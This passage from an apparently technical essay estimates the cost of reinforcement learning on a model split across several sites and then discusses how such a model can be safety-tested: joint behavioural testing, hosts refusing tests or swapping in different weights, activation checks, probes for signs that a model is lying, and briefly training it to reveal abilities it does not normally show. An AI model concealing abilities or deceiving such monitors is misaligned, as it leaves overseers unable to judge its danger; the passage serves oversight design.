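The alternative is to generate answers through the same pipeline that trains the model. Each site would have some chips for training its stage and others for running it. After an update, the site would copy the stage's new weights from the training chips to the others over its own cables. For a model of INTELLECT-2's size divided among four sites, each site would copy about 15 GB. No weights would move between sites, so the 14-minute broadcast would be unnecessary.

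Scoring is easy to separate from the weights, because a program that checks a proof or runs code needs only the answer's text. The optimizer also needs the probability the current model gives each token of an answer. The sites can calculate these probabilities in one ordinary forward pass, since the answer is already complete.

The difficult part is the age of the answers. INTELLECT-2's training cluster took about 22 minutes per round. If a split model trained at that pace and needed 2.5 hours to write its longest answers, it would complete almost seven rounds before they were ready. That is beyond the four rounds that Jaghouar and colleagues tested. The coalition could respond in several ways:

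- Slowing each round to 38 minutes would keep the answers within four rounds, but the run would take 70% longer.
- Limiting answers to 10,000 tokens, the longest target in INTELLECT-2, would reduce the wait to 50 minutes, or just over two rounds. This would rule out problems that need longer reasoning.
- Speculative decoding with four tokens per circuit would bring even a 30,000-token answer down to less than two rounds.
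- Placing the sites closer together would shorten every circuit. Two sites on either side of the Atlantic would need 49 minutes for the longest answers.

The sites would also have to change versions together. If site A switched to new weights halfway through an answer while site B kept the old ones, the two stages would not quite match. Each site could keep both versions and label every answer with the one it uses, but this would take more memory.

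These estimates, which are calculated rather than measured, suggest that reinforcement learning on a split model is slow but workable, and that it needs more memory than the same training in one place. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest generating answers through a pipeline to fit large models on consumer chips, but INTELLECT-2 did not use this method. Pluralis describes Agora as a system for pretraining, so its three runs up to September 2026 don't test reinforcement learning either. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, in a centralised setting.

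If a coalition pretrains the model in parts and then assembles it at one site for reinforcement learning, that site's host will have the complete weights just before the model reaches its full ability, and could do the remaining training alone. A coalition may still be tempted to do this because it would be faster.

### Inspecting a model that nobody can assemble

Splitting a model to prevent misuse may also make it harder to find out whether the model is dangerous. Long and colleagues concede that UPM prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, and so prevents safety evaluations such as checking the activations for unwanted correlations. They add that it could help someone run a harmful service without fear of a takedown or forensic investigation. As a remedy, they propose that a varied group of participants jointly monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules for its use,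 with openly logged measurements that outsiders can check.

The worry that a model would be hard to take down applies mainly to open networks, where anonymous participants hold many copies of each stage. In a coalition with one site per stage, any host can disable the model by switching off its own machines.

Joint testing can cover most questions about behaviour, since testers only need to send text and read the replies. A thousand independent tests can run in parallel and take only as long as the longest one. Tests that depend on earlier replies are slower. If a tester tries to talk the model into misbehaving over 20 replies of 1,000 tokens each, the replies alone take 100 minutes at 0.3 seconds per token.

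A more serious problem is that every host has to cooperate. A host could refuse a test that might embarrass it, or substitute different weights for its stage during the test. INTELLECT-2 used a partial safeguard against substitution, in which volunteers sent coded summaries of the model's final activations and trusted machines recomputed those activations to check that the volunteers had used the right weights. Checking was up to 100 times as fast as generating the answers. In a split model, the checker would need the weights of the stage being checked, so the coalition would have to let an inspector work inside each site or give a second host the same stage.

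Each holder can examine its own part in some depth. It can record the activations in its layers and train a probe, a small program that detects whether they contain certain information, such as signs that the model is lying. If the hosts use UPM, a morph changes the activations at the border, and a probe trained on them stops working unless the host adjusts the probe with the morph's matrix before deleting that matrix.

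Agora is a modest example of inspection by stage. Avraham and colleagues compared saved copies of individual stages to see how far they had drifted apart, and found that the differences jumped temporarily when machines failed to exchange their weights. They also tracked the size of the gradients at each stage. These checks revealed faults in the training process, which are much easier to find than a dangerous intention.

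Some research needs the whole model. To trace how information moves from the first layer to the last, researchers have to combine activations from every site, and sharing those activations would help a dishonest host train replacements for the stages it lacks. Researchers may also want to train the model briefly to reveal abilities it does not normally show. The sites can do this through the pipeline on temporary copies of their stages, but each experiment takes up machines in several countries and needs every host's consent.

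The members could settle much of this before training starts by agreeing on which tests every host must support and giving inspectors access to each site. The inspectors should take away only their results, because copying the weights at every site would give them the whole model.
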